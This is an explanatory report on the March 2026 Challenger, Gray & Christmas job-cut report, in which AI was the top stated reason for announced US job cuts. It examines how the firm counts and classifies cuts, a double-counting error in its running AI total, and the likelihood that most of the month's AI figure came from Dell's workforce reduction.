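# The March 2026 Challenger report and AI as a stated reason for US job cuts

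## What the March 2026 report said

The Challenger report is a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiles it, is a Chicago outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. The firm sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave, and it has listed artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason since 2023. AI was the top reason in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for March, published on 2 April. US employers announced 60,620 cuts that month and cited AI for 15,341 of them, about one in four.

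According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About us* page, James Challenger lost his job in 1961, found little help for people out of work, and in 1966 founded the first outplacement firm in the United States. The firm's tables of job cuts go back to 1989. Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer, usually speaks for the firm about them.

An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it has eliminated or will eliminate, even if nobody has left yet. The exchange operator CME Group (2026), which includes the count in its economic releases, warns that the count combines cuts due soon with cuts due much later, and layoffs with attrition (people leaving and not being replaced). The count also misses jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period. In a note on the April figures, CME Group added that some announced cuts may never happen.

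Official layoff figures count dismissals that have already happened. In *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated from a sample of about 21,000 workplaces that US employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March. That is about thirty times the Challenger total, but both figures can be right. The official one includes people fired for misconduct, the end of temporary and seasonal jobs, and 274,000 dismissals at private workplaces with fewer than ten staff, few of which would announce job cuts publicly.

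Unemployment describes people's situation, not what employers did. A person counts as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had looked for it in the previous four weeks, though people awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put the number of unemployed people at 7.2 million in March, or 4.3% of the labor force. Fewer than half had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The rest had quit, or were entering or re-entering the labor market. Someone who goes straight from a layoff into another job never appears in the figure, so 15,341 cuts attributed to AI do not mean 15,341 newly unemployed people.

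### AI among the stated reasons

Employers announced 60,620 job cuts in March, 25% more than the 48,307 in February. Challenger does not seasonally adjust its figures, so part of the increase may be seasonal. Technology companies announced 18,720 of the March cuts, most of them at the computer maker Dell.

The firm works from what employers say about their own cuts, and the main reasons came out as follows.

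| Stated reason | March 2026 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 15,341 | 27,645 |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 13,931 | 37,405 |
| Restructuring | 8,726 | 37,916 |
| Market and economic conditions | 6,597 | 45,103 |
| Cost-cutting | 6,514 | 15,982 |
| Acquisition or merger | 3,693 | 7,534 |
| Contract loss | 401 | 31,817 |
| All reasons | 60,620 | 217,362 |

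AI was the leading stated reason for job cuts in March, but it ranked fifth for the first quarter, with about 13% of all cuts. More than half of its quarterly total came in March. AI also ranked fifth in February, when it was cited for 4,680 cuts, about 10% of that month's total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for February. Closings ranked first that month, with 10,736 cuts.

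The ranking of the reasons could easily have been different. AI led closings by 1,410 cuts in March, about the size of one mid-sized corporate layoff announcement. The ranking also depends on how Challenger defines its categories. Restructuring and cost-cutting are hard to tell apart from the outside, and together they account for 15,240 cuts, almost exactly as many as AI.

A few announcements can change how the reasons for job cuts rank. Contract loss was the fourth-largest reason of the quarter, but employers cited it for only 401 cuts in March, compared with 31,416 in January and February. Transportation companies announced 31,243 cuts in January alone. The last two totals are close enough to suggest that they are largely the same jobs, and that a handful of employers, or even one, put contract loss ahead of AI for the quarter.

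### The comparison with March 2025

Announced cuts were, however, down 78% from March 2025, when employers had announced 275,240. The whole of the fall came from government, and the federal government accounted for almost all of the 2025 figure for government.

In early 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce, in an effort led by the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). *Agency Workforce Changes*, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the main steps. The administration froze hiring, told agencies to identify recent hires still on probation whom they did not want to keep, and ordered agencies to prepare for layoffs. It also offered "deferred resignation", under which employees who agreed to leave by 30 September could go on paid leave until then. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Federal Cuts Dominate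 March 2025 Total* (2025) attributes 280,253 planned cuts in February and March to DOGE, among federal workers and contractors at 27 agencies. Of these cuts, 216,670 came in March. Andy Challenger said at the time that without them March would have been "a fairly quiet month for layoffs".

Taking government out of both years gives a very different comparison.

| Announced cuts | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
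|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% | 497,052 | 217,362 | −56% |
| Government | 216,915 | 1,127 | −99% | 279,445 | 2,270 | −99% |
| All other employers | 58,325 | 59,493 | +2% | 217,607 | 215,092 | −1% |

AI rose to the top of the list of stated reasons in March 2026, when employers outside government announced about as many job cuts as a year before. Their cuts over the whole first quarter were also about level with the year before. The quarter's total of 217,362 was the lowest for a first quarter since 2022, but slightly above the first-quarter average since 1989 of 208,009.

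The federal cuts are also the best available example of how an announced cut can differ from a layoff. In March 2025, Challenger counted 216,915 government cuts, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded about 7,000 federal layoffs and discharges. Many of the people leaving were still on the payroll, on paid leave. Others had not yet received notice, and some never would, because Challenger found that agencies had already rescinded 3,972 cuts.

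The federal workforce did eventually shrink. The federal personnel office, OPM, expected about 317,000 employees to leave during 2025, more than 90% of them through voluntary programs or ordinary attrition. Deferred resignation alone accounted for roughly 154,000. *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported about 24,000 involuntary departures. GAO later put the year's total departures higher, at nearly 378,000 from 22 large agencies, against 127,000 hires, and found that about 65% of the departures came in the second half of the year. By March 2026, federal employment was 355,000 below its October 2024 peak, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Challenger's count therefore gave a fair idea of the scale of the coming reduction, but it was off by a factor of about thirty as a measure of government layoffs that month.

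That is an extreme case, and a company that announces 1,000 layoffs is probably more likely to carry them out on schedule than a government facing lawsuits. But the 15,341 cuts listed under AI are counted the same way. They are announced cuts, and the table does not show whether anyone has left those positions, or how.

The distortion from 2025 shrinks over the year but does not disappear. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 692,510 cuts for January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025, with government cuts down 92%. Those figures imply that cuts outside government fell by between 22% and 25%. By late autumn there was a real decline in announced cuts, unlike in March.

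### Other sectors and hiring plans

A flat total outside government can hide a good deal of movement between industries. It did so here. The technology sector led the first quarter with 52,050 cuts, and these were the other large changes:

| Sector | March 2026 | Q1 2026 | Q1 2025 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 539 | 32,241 | 4,017 | +703% |
| Health care and health products | 4,292 | 23,520 | 11,840 | +99% |
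| Education | 5,258 | 11,467 | 4,242 | +170% |
| Retail | 2,446 | 8,894 | 57,084 | −84% |

Transportation and health care both had their highest first-quarter job cuts on record. Retail had 48,190 fewer cuts than in the first quarter of 2025, which offset most of the increases in other industries.

The flat total outside government is equally compatible with AI having caused a substantial number of job cuts and with employers having made much the same cuts as before but given a new reason for some of them. If AI had been adding to the usual number of cuts, the total might have been expected to rise. But retailers had cut unusually heavily in early 2025, and the end of that wave could have masked an increase from AI or from anything else.

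Challenger also counts the hires that employers announce, which rose to 32,826 in March from 12,755 in February and were 149% above March 2025. Just over a fifth were for seasonal summer jobs. Entertainment and leisure companies planned the most hires (8,071), followed by aerospace and defense (5,450) and government (4,203), while technology companies planned 100.

Hiring plans for the quarter came to 50,887, which Challenger reports as a 6% fall from 53,867 a year earlier. The federal cuts also affect this comparison, because the firm counted 3,972 rescinded cuts as hiring plans in 2025. Without them, hiring plans rose by about 2%. Announced plans cover very little of actual hiring. Employers hired 5.6 million people in March by the official estimate, mostly without telling the press, so subtracting announced hires from announced cuts would not give a net loss of jobs.

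### From stated reason to cause

Challenger wrote in its summary of the March figures that AI "led all reasons for job cuts". The trade publication CFO Dive (2026) soon made the stronger claim that AI was "the leading cause of U.S. layoff announcements in March". Challenger has not always distinguished reasons from causes either. AI topped the monthly list again in April, with 21,490 cuts, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month described it as the year's "third-leading cause of layoff plans".

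The reason an employer gives for job cuts can be the actual cause, as when a company automates a task, dismisses the people who did it, and cites AI. Andy Challenger thinks some of this is happening, and in March he pointed to technology companies, where AI can take over coding. But he also said, "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs." In that case, the employer cuts jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not any software can do the work. Both kinds of cut can appear in the same row of the table.

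Some skeptics question whether AI is the sole cause of the cuts that employers attribute to it, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. By October, the year's AI total was above 112,000, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautioned that the count records the reasons employers give in their announcements and does not independently measure what caused each cut. The article also quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market analytics firm Lightcast, on the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

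Employers named AI more often than anything else in March 2026. Was it also what cost the most people their jobs?

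## How Challenger counts a job cut and assigns a reason

Challenger bases its count on public announcements. The most detailed outside account of the count is *The Timing of Mass Layoff Episodes* (Weingarden 2017), by a Federal Reserve economist who obtained the firm's records for 2007 to 2012. The paper describes the records as a compilation of all publicly available information on announced US layoffs, including news reports and companies' financial reports.

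CME Group names a different source, mass layoff data from state labor departments. Those departments receive WARN notices, which US law requires employers with 100 or more staff to give before a mass layoff or plant closing. Challenger may well use these notices, but they cannot be its only source. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022) collected them from states that account for almost 85% of new claims for unemployment benefits. The notices covered roughly 270,000 workers a year from 2014 to 2019, while Challenger counted an average of about 526,000 cuts a year.

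### From announcement to entry

Each entry in the records that Weingarden used lists an employer, date, location, stated reason and number of workers affected. The six years of records contained more than 17,000 entries covering about four million workers, an average of about 235 per entry.

The number of job-cut plans changes much less from month to month than the number of jobs cut. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), the firm tracked nearly 450 separate plans that month, up from just under 400 in September. The number of plans rose by about an eighth, but the cuts in them nearly tripled, from 54,064 to 153,074. A month's total therefore depends heavily on the size of the biggest plans.

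Challenger counts a cut in the month it becomes public, and some of the people may already have left by then. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) took Dell's cuts from the company's annual filing, which looks back over a financial year, so some of those people had probably left well before March. The software company Oracle had reportedly started laying people off in late March but had not said how many. Challenger mentioned Oracle among the layoffs likely to come, so it had apparently not counted Oracle's cuts yet.

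The location is either the site of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement, and this greatly affects the state figures. Blumenfeld's totals for 2025 include 303,778 cuts in the District of Columbia, almost as many as the 308,167 for government employers nationwide, although most federal employees work outside the capital.

Challenger classifies each job cut by the employer's industry, regardless of the worker's job. A programmer laid off by a bank counts under finance, and a receptionist laid off by a software company counts under technology. Outsourcing firms count under services. If a technology company replaced an outsourced help desk with a chatbot, the job losses could therefore appear under services, and the outsourcing firm might well cite contract loss as the reason.

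### One reason for each cut

The cuts listed by reason in the March table add up to exactly 60,620, the total for the month, so Challenger counts each cut under only one reason. A single announcement could still be split between reasons. If Challenger filed 600 of an employer's 1,000 cuts under closings and 400 under AI, the table would still add up.

Challenger has a separate category, "No Reason Provided", for employers that give no reason. It held 259 cuts in March, or 0.4% of the total, and 21,918 in 2025, or 1.8%. Such small shares are a little surprising, because Krolikowski and Lunsford do not list a reason for the layoff among the compulsory details in a WARN notice, which are the site, the expected date of the first departure and the number of workers. Either employers nearly always give a reason somewhere else, or Challenger's staff often infer one from the context. The published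 figures fit both explanations.

It is less clear what happens when an employer gives several reasons or changes its account. Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, describes such a case at the delivery company UPS. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Presumably someone at Challenger decides whether to file such cuts under AI, cost-cutting or something else.

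The monthly reports contain two short notes on method, one about location and the other explaining that some reductions consist of workers who take early retirement or other offers to leave. Neither note gives a rule for choosing between several reasons, recognizing when a news story and a state notice describe the same layoff, or separating American jobs from foreign ones. Challenger may have written rules for these cases, but no published version has been found.

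Even with a clear rule, a single reason would often leave out part of why a company cut jobs. Weingarden matched Challenger's records to the accounts of publicly traded companies and found that a fall in revenue made a layoff announcement more likely in the same quarter and in each of the next four. The period studied includes a deep recession, and companies may behave differently in better times. But a layoff announced in March 2026 could follow a year of weak sales and still appear in the table under AI, if the employer gave that reason when announcing it.

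### AI, automation and restructuring

Challenger has apparently never published a definition of its AI category, but the category has included both jobs replaced by AI and jobs cut to pay for it almost from the start. Constantz reported in February 2024 that the firm had counted more than 4,600 cuts attributed to AI since the previous May. They included jobs whose tasks the technology had taken over and jobs employers had cut to free up money for hiring people with AI experience.

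In April 2026, Andy Challenger still described much the same mix to the trade publication IT Brew (2026). So the category was already broad in early 2024, when the count was small. A later decision to include job cuts made to pay for AI cannot explain the growth since then, although the firm may have applied the category differently in other ways.

Challenger also uses a second technology category, whose label has changed. The table for 2025 lists it as "Technological Update (possibly AI)", with 20,219 cuts. Challenger counted these separately from cuts for which employers directly named AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) described 17,375 cuts so far that year as "explicitly attributed to artificial intelligence".

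A category called "Technological Update (automation)" appeared in 2026, with 1,353 cuts in the first quarter, all in February. Blumenfeld's February table has both labels and shows no cuts under the automation label for all of 2025. The automation label seems to be the newer one, but the reports do not explain whether it replaced the other or means something different.

The choice of label substantially changes the 2025 figures. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, and adding the "possibly AI" cuts would raise that total by 37%, to 75,055. For the first quarter of 2026, adding the automation cuts would raise the AI total by only 5%.

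The larger uncertainty concerns categories that do not mention technology. Challenger's categories describe different things. "Tariffs" is an outside cause, "Cost-Cutting" is an aim, and "Closing" is the form the cut takes. Suppose a company shuts a customer service department because software now answers most questions, and tells the press it is restructuring to lower costs. Challenger could reasonably file those jobs under closing, restructuring, cost-cutting, automation or AI.

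Employers cited restructuring or cost-cutting for 215,003 cuts in 2025. If a tenth of those had involved AI and Challenger had filed them under AI, the AI count for the year would have been about 39% higher. Nobody knows the actual share, and some cuts filed under AI may belong under restructuring instead.

### What the count includes and leaves out

The count is broad in some ways and narrow in others.

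| Event | In the count? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition, if the employer announces it as a cut | Yes | The totals do not separate it from layoffs |
| Early retirement and buyouts | Yes | Buyouts also have their own category, with 361 cuts in March |
| Plans that run for several years | Yes | Near and distant cuts go into the same total |
| Announced cuts that never happen | Yes | Challenger listed the rescinded federal cuts of 2025 as hiring plans |
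| Contractors | Sometimes | The count of federal cuts included them |
| Jobs abroad at US-based employers | Possibly | The reports give no rule |
| Layoffs at small employers | Rarely | Few of them make the news or have to file a notice |
| Jobs cut in small batches over a long period | No | No single announcement covers them |
| Vacancies that the employer never fills | No | Unless the employer announces a reduction in staff |

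Challenger's count may include jobs abroad, which matters for large technology companies. Challenger describes its subject as cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which specifies the location of the employer but not of the job. Weingarden found that multinational companies sometimes report only their worldwide headcount. If Challenger takes a reduction from such a filing, it may be unable to tell how many of the jobs were in the United States. Its location rule does not help, because it can assign the whole reduction to the state where the company has its headquarters.

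Large employers also dominate the count. Weingarden matched more than 800 listed companies to Challenger's records, which together employed 24.1 million people, roughly 20% of US private employment at the time. Big layoffs are hard to hide because the law requires notice of them and listed companies have to publish accounts. A firm with 30 employees that lets five go usually gives no such notice and publishes no accounts.

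The most serious gap in Challenger's count, as a measure of AI's effects, may be the hires that employers never make. Johnny Taylor, who heads the Society for Human Resource Management, told Constantz that many employers would shrink quietly by hiring fewer people. In the same article, from early 2024, Andy Challenger said his firm was "certainly undercounting" the jobs lost to AI because employers wanted to avoid the headlines. Some employers may since have come to see mentioning AI as good publicity, but a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave still has no job cuts to announce.

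Readers cannot tell from the published tables whether these omissions outweigh the jobs in the AI row that no software has taken over.

### Two totals for AI cuts since 2023

In its March figures, Challenger published two totals for job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. The PDF gives 107,094, or 3.7% of all cuts in the period, while Blumenfeld's web version gives 99,470, or 3.5%. Challenger does not mention the difference in either version.

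The web total is correct. This reconstruction is based on the published figures, not on an explanation from Challenger. The later monthly figures can be added to the running total of 71,825 in the report for December 2025.

| End of | AI-attributed cuts in the month | Correct running total | Total in the PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 142 | 71,825 | 71,825 |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 79,449 | — |
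| February 2026 | 4,680 | 84,129 | 91,753 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 99,470 | 107,094 |

The running total in the February PDF was already too high by 7,624, exactly the number of AI-attributed cuts in January. Most likely, someone added the 12,304 cuts for the year so far, instead of the 4,680 for February, to the end-of-January total of 79,449. That counts January twice and gives 91,753. Adding March's 15,341 cuts to that figure gives 107,094.

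The web version has two smaller mistakes. It gives the 99,470 cuts attributed to AI since the start of 2023 as 3.5% of all cuts in that period, but Challenger's annual and quarterly totals add up to 2,906,771 cuts, which makes the share 3.4%. Just below the March figures, the page repeats February's statement that employers had cited AI for 12,304 cuts so far in 2026. The total through March was 27,645.

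The double count no longer appears in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026), which gives 173,568 AI-attributed cuts since 2023, including 101,743 in 2026. Subtracting the 2026 cuts leaves 71,825, the correct figure for the end of 2025. The error never affected the March count of 15,341, but the figure of 107,094 overstates the total by almost 8%.

Challenger sometimes corrects its reports. In January 2026 it announced that its November report had compared eleven months of 2025 with the whole of 2024. The corrected increase in job cuts was 62%, not 54%. But it seems not to revise its monthly counts. According to an older handbook entry, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, the firm does not revise figures it has already released. If that is still the practice, a layoff plan that an employer later shrinks or abandons stays in the count at its original size.

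### How well announced cuts predict layoffs

Despite these gaps, the count could still give useful warning of layoffs if announcements and layoffs rise and fall together. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, tests this by comparing Challenger's seasonally adjusted quarterly totals with the official estimate of layoffs and discharges, excluding the pandemic. It uses a Granger test, which checks whether past announcements improve a forecast of layoffs that already accounts for past layoffs.

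Announcements improved the forecast, and the result was statistically significant at the 1% level, meaning that a result this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if announcements had no predictive value. The post does not give the size of the improvement, so announcements could be a reliable guide to layoffs but add very little to the forecast. The test also combines cuts for all reasons, so it does not show whether employers carry out the cuts they attribute to AI more or less often than other cuts.

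Announcements are a poorer guide to recessions. Econbrowser's *The Layoff Announcement-Labor Force Ratio and Recessions, 1989-2025* (2026) divides announced cuts by the size of the labor force. The ratio rose before each recession or during its first quarter, but also jumped in 1998, 2011 and 2015, when no recession followed.

The data company Haver Analytics has published a simpler comparison, between announced cuts and the change in the number of people on employers' payrolls. Its *Challenger Layoffs Fell Back* (2008) reports a 79% correlation over the previous ten years between more announced cuts and weaker job growth, with both series covering three months at a time. A year later, when the data included most of 2008's financial crisis, *Challenger Layoffs Remained High* (Moeller, 2009) gave a correlation of 67%. Announced cuts accounted for about 62% of the variation in job growth in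 the first calculation and 45% in the second. The two series moved together, but these correlations do not show that announcements came first.

Weekly claims for unemployment benefits may give the same warning just as early. The blog Statistical Ideas (2014) compared charts of the two series, without a statistical test, and found that Challenger's figures had no lead over claims. The blog also noted a problem with the Challenger count, which makes the downturn of the early 2000s look worse for workers than the Great Recession. Employers announced 1.96 million cuts in 2001 and 1.29 million in 2009.

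More recently, the link seems to have weakened. When Challenger reported 153,074 cuts for October 2025, *Challenging The Challenger Report*, from the investment research service Yardeni QuickTakes, noted that benefit claims had not confirmed the jump. A government shutdown had interrupted the official claims data, so the comparison relied on a Bloomberg News estimate, which showed claims falling. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025), a forecasting firm, wrote that November that the relationship between Challenger's figures and actual layoffs "has loosened lately". The American Staffing Association's *The week of April 22, 2026* (2026) similarly reported that layoff announcements were not fully turning into higher unemployment.

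Pantheon considered WARN notices a better early signal, and there is good evidence that they are useful. Krolikowski and Lunsford found, in monthly data from 28 states, that a rise in the number of workers under notice predicted more benefit claims, higher unemployment and lower employment. The predictions were strongest over two months, which fits the 60 days' notice the law requires. In a test covering 2008 to 2019, adding the notices to a forecasting model also improved its predictions of national unemployment more than two months ahead. Krolikowski and Lunsford did not test Challenger's figures the same way, so their results cannot show how much better the notices are.

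Challenger adds job cuts from WARN notices and from announcements to investors to the same total. A WARN notice names a workplace and the date the first people are due to leave, and an employer that gives too little warning can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits. An announcement to investors may contain only a round number and a target year.

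## Which employers make up the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI

About 11,000 of the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI in March probably came from one company, Dell. Challenger's report does not list the employers in its AI category, so this is an inference from the published totals and Dell's annual filing. If it is right, all other employers together made about 4,300 AI-attributed cuts, slightly fewer than in February.

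Challenger, Gray & Christmas wrote that the month's total was "made up primarily" of the reduction at Dell. It must have meant the technology total of 18,720, because half of the cuts by all employers is nearly three times Dell's reduction.

### Dell's annual filing

Dell filed its annual report with the US securities regulator on 16 March, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent From FY 2023*. Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026) lists a workforce of approximately 97,000 people on 30 January 2026. The company had reported about 108,000 a year earlier. The figure of 11,000 is the difference between these rounded headcounts, so the actual fall could be between about 10,000 and 12,000.

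All of that fall had happened by the end of January, more than six weeks before the filing. The figure also covers Dell's operations worldwide, in over 170 countries, and Dell does not say alongside the figure how many of the jobs were in the United States.

The 11,000 were also not necessarily all layoffs. Some of the fall may have been attrition, because Dell had been limiting outside hiring. FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* noted that there was no breakdown between layoffs and eliminated open positions. A small part of the fall may not have involved lost jobs. Dell completed the sale of its cybersecurity subsidiary Secureworks on 3 February 2025, just after the earlier headcount, so any Secureworks staff in the 108,000 would have left Dell's workforce by moving to a new owner.

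Layoffs clearly played a substantial part, though. Dell recorded $569 million in severance charges over the year, or about $52,000 per job in the net reduction. It still owed $136 million of severance at the end of January, down from $238 million a year before, so most of the people it laid off had probably received their severance before Challenger counted them.

The reduction was the third of about 10% in a row.

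| Financial year ending | Employees at year end | Fall over the year | Severance charges | Of which research and development | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 120,000 | 13,000 | $648 million | $40 million | $88.4 billion |
| January 2025 | 108,000 | 12,000 | $693 million | $119 million | $95.6 billion |
| January 2026 | 97,000 | 11,000 | $569 million | $130 million | $113.5 billion |

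### The reasons Dell gave

Dell attributed its smaller workforce to "disciplined cost management", carried out alongside what it calls business modernization. It lists employee reorganizations, limits on outside hiring and other steps to match its spending to its priorities. It says separately that severance costs relate mainly to employees affected by "cost management initiatives". Dell does not cite AI as a reason in either passage, or in the statement it sent to CRN, which was about staying competitive and serving customers.

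Dell comes closest to linking AI to its smaller workforce in the description of its strategy. It calls AI the next wave of technological innovation and says that in each such wave it looks for ways to work differently and to reduce costs "by leveraging new technology to optimize business processes". Someone at Challenger could reasonably have read this as such a link, although Dell does not mention jobs there and "new technology" could cover almost any software.

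The timing also makes it hard to treat AI as the main cause. Dell announced a cut of roughly 5% in 2023 in response to the global economy, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year*. Its workforce then shrank by about 10% in the year to February 2024. The following year, headcount fell from 120,000 to 108,000, and Dell gave much the same explanation as in 2026, as Reuters' *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025* shows. AI may have taken over from older forms of cost-cutting during 2025 while Dell kept its standard wording. Still, Dell had already been shrinking at the same rate for two years, so a third year of cuts can be explained without AI.

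Weak sales don't explain Dell's job cuts either. Its revenue rose 19% in the year to January 2026, and its operating income rose 31%. Much of the growth came from AI servers, where revenue rose 166% to $24.7 billion. Dell was making money from AI while it cut staff, but that doesn't mean AI was doing the work of the people who left.

Some evidence points the other way. Dell's severance charges in research and development more than tripled in two years, from $40 million to $130 million, while its total severance charges fell. Most of Dell's research and development spending goes on software, and coding is the work that Andy Challenger thinks AI can already replace. However, Dell's total research and development spending also rose, by 3%, and the severance figures do not show which jobs Dell cut or what happened to the work.

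Bob Venero, who runs a company that sells Dell's products, told CRN that investment in AI was making Dell more efficient. He also attributed the smaller workforce to market conditions, the sale of the software company VMware and the integration of EMC, which Dell bought in 2016. AI may well have contributed to the reduction, but Dell has published nothing about it that could be used to estimate how much.

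### Why Challenger probably filed Dell under AI

If most of the 18,720 technology cuts were at Dell, Challenger must have counted more than 9,360 there. The only reasons in the March table with that many cuts are AI, with 15,341, and closings, with 13,931. Restructuring is next, with 8,726.

Comparing March with January and February makes it much more likely that Challenger filed Dell's cuts under AI than under closings. The January figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' January report. The last column is based on the assumption that Challenger counted 11,000 cuts at Dell and filed all of them under that row's reason.

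| Stated reason | January | February | March | March cuts left for other employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 4,680 | 15,341 | 4,341 |
| Closing | 12,738 | 10,736 | 13,931 | 2,931 |

The number of cuts attributed to AI rose by 10,661 from February to March, almost exactly the size of Dell's reduction. Cuts attributed to closings rose by only 3,195. If these included Dell's reduction, cuts from closings at all other employers would have fallen by almost three-quarters in a month. Dell also did not mention closing a site or business unit when it explained its lower headcount.

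Leaving Dell out of the AI category raises a further problem. Without Dell's 11,000 cuts, the technology total falls to 7,720. Even if all of those were attributed to AI, at least 7,621 AI-attributed cuts would have had to come from other industries. That is possible, but Andy Challenger singled out technology companies in April, telling IT Brew that more and more of them were directly attributing their job cuts to AI.

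Challenger could also have split Dell's cuts between several reasons. If it had filed half under AI and half under restructuring, other employers would have had about 9,800 AI-attributed cuts, twice as many as in February, and about 3,200 restructuring cuts, roughly a third of February's number. Monthly totals do move that much, so a split is possible, but it would require two large changes in opposite directions. Filing all of Dell's cuts under AI would explain the totals without either change.

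The state figures suggest that Challenger counted most or all of Dell's 11,000 cuts, although it may have counted fewer, perhaps because it tried to leave out jobs abroad. Dell has its headquarters in Round Rock, Texas, and Challenger listed 15,793 cuts in Texas in March, up from 606 in February. No other state had more than 7,000. The Texas total is consistent with Challenger assigning Dell's worldwide cuts to its headquarters, although other Texas employers must have contributed several thousand. The state figures don't show what reason Challenger recorded for Dell's cuts.

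Together, the figures make it very likely that Challenger attributed most of Dell's cuts to AI. Only Challenger could confirm this, and no public statement from the firm about how it classified Dell has been found.

Challenger reported that employers cited AI for 15,341 cuts in March, but Dell's account of its headcount cites costs and reorganization. If the inference is correct, Challenger may have relied on something else Dell said, or it may have drawn its own conclusion from Dell's focus on AI. In the second case, most of the month's AI total would reflect Challenger's judgment and not a reason an employer gave.

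### The March figures without Dell

Without the 11,000 cuts at Dell, the March cuts attributed to AI would have numbered 4,341, or 9% of the remaining 49,620, close to February's 10%. AI would have ranked fifth among the stated reasons, behind closings, restructuring, market conditions and cost-cutting. It also ranked fifth in February.

These results do not depend on the exact size of the Dell entry. If Dell made up only just over half of the technology cuts Challenger counted, the minimum consistent with the word "primarily", excluding it would leave AI with about 5,980 cuts. AI would then account for 12% of the remaining total and still rank fifth.

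Leaving Dell out altogether is a little artificial, because its workforce did shrink. Challenger could instead have counted the cuts under one of the reasons Dell gave.

| Treatment of 11,000 cuts at Dell | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share of all cuts | Leading reason in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed under AI | 15,341 | 25% | AI (15,341) |
| Filed under restructuring | 4,341 | 7% | Restructuring (19,726) |
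| Filed under cost-cutting | 4,341 | 7% | Cost-cutting (17,514) |
| Left out | 4,341 | 9% | Closings (13,931) |

Of these, restructuring and cost-cutting are the closest to Dell's own words. If Dell's cuts had been counted under restructuring instead of AI, restructuring would have had 48,916 cuts from January to March, overtaking market and economic conditions, which led with 45,103. AI's share of the quarter's cuts would have been about 8% instead of 13%.

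Dell also complicates the comparison with 2025, because Challenger seems to have treated a very similar filing differently that year. Dell reported a fall of 12,000 in its headcount on 25 March 2025, but the running totals in Challenger's February and March 2026 reports imply only 4,244 cuts in Texas in March 2025, too few to include it. Challenger may have counted the reduction in April, recorded it under another location or not counted it.

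Employers outside government announced 2% more cuts in March 2026 than a year earlier, but that increase may be due to Dell. If the 2026 total includes 11,000 cuts at Dell and the 2025 total includes none, the other employers outside government announced 17% fewer cuts than a year earlier, in the same month that AI became the leading reason for job cuts.

### The other 4,300 cuts

The employers behind the remaining AI-attributed cuts are much harder to identify. Challenger publishes its totals by industry, by state and by reason in separate tables, so outsiders cannot tell which industries the AI cuts came from. Strictly speaking, all 15,341 cuts are unidentified. If the inference about Dell is right, about 4,300 (28%) remain unidentified, or at most about 6,000 if Challenger counted only part of Dell's reduction.

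In the March report, Challenger connected layoffs at Meta's Reality Labs division with the company's move towards AI, but it did not say how many there were or whether the March total included them.

Banks and other financial companies may also account for some of the cuts attributed to AI. They announced 5,114 cuts in March, compared with 648 in February, and Andy Challenger said that AI was affecting them. He also said they were carrying out "traditional cost-cutting initiatives", so AI may not explain the whole increase.

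It is also impossible to tell how many employers were involved. In the older records Weingarden studied, the average entry covered about 235 workers. At that size, 4,341 cuts would come from about 18 announcements, but two or three large companies could have made all of them.

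## Technology job cuts in the first quarter of 2026

Dell's cuts also make up a large part of the March report's total for technology companies. These companies announced 52,050 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 25% of the cuts by all employers. That was 40% more than the 37,097 they announced in the first quarter of 2025, and the most for a first quarter since 2023.

Amazon alone accounts for the increase over 2025. The sector's total rose by 14,953, or 40%, and Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January. Without Amazon, the total would have been 36,050, 3% lower than a year before. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 total still includes any large announcements from that year. But the 40% rise does not show that technology companies in general were cutting more jobs.

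### The larger wave of 2023

Technology companies announced about twice as many cuts at the start of 2023. The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Rise 15% in March 2023* (2023), and its figure for 2024 comes from the firm's *Job Cuts Jump in March 2024 to Highest Total Since January 2023* (2024).

| First quarter | Technology cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
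|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 267 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 102,391 | 38% |
| 2024 | 42,442 | 16% |
| 2025 | 37,097 | 7% |
| 2026 | 52,050 | 24% |

The federal cuts explain the low share in 2025. Among employers outside government, technology companies announced 17% of the cuts that quarter.
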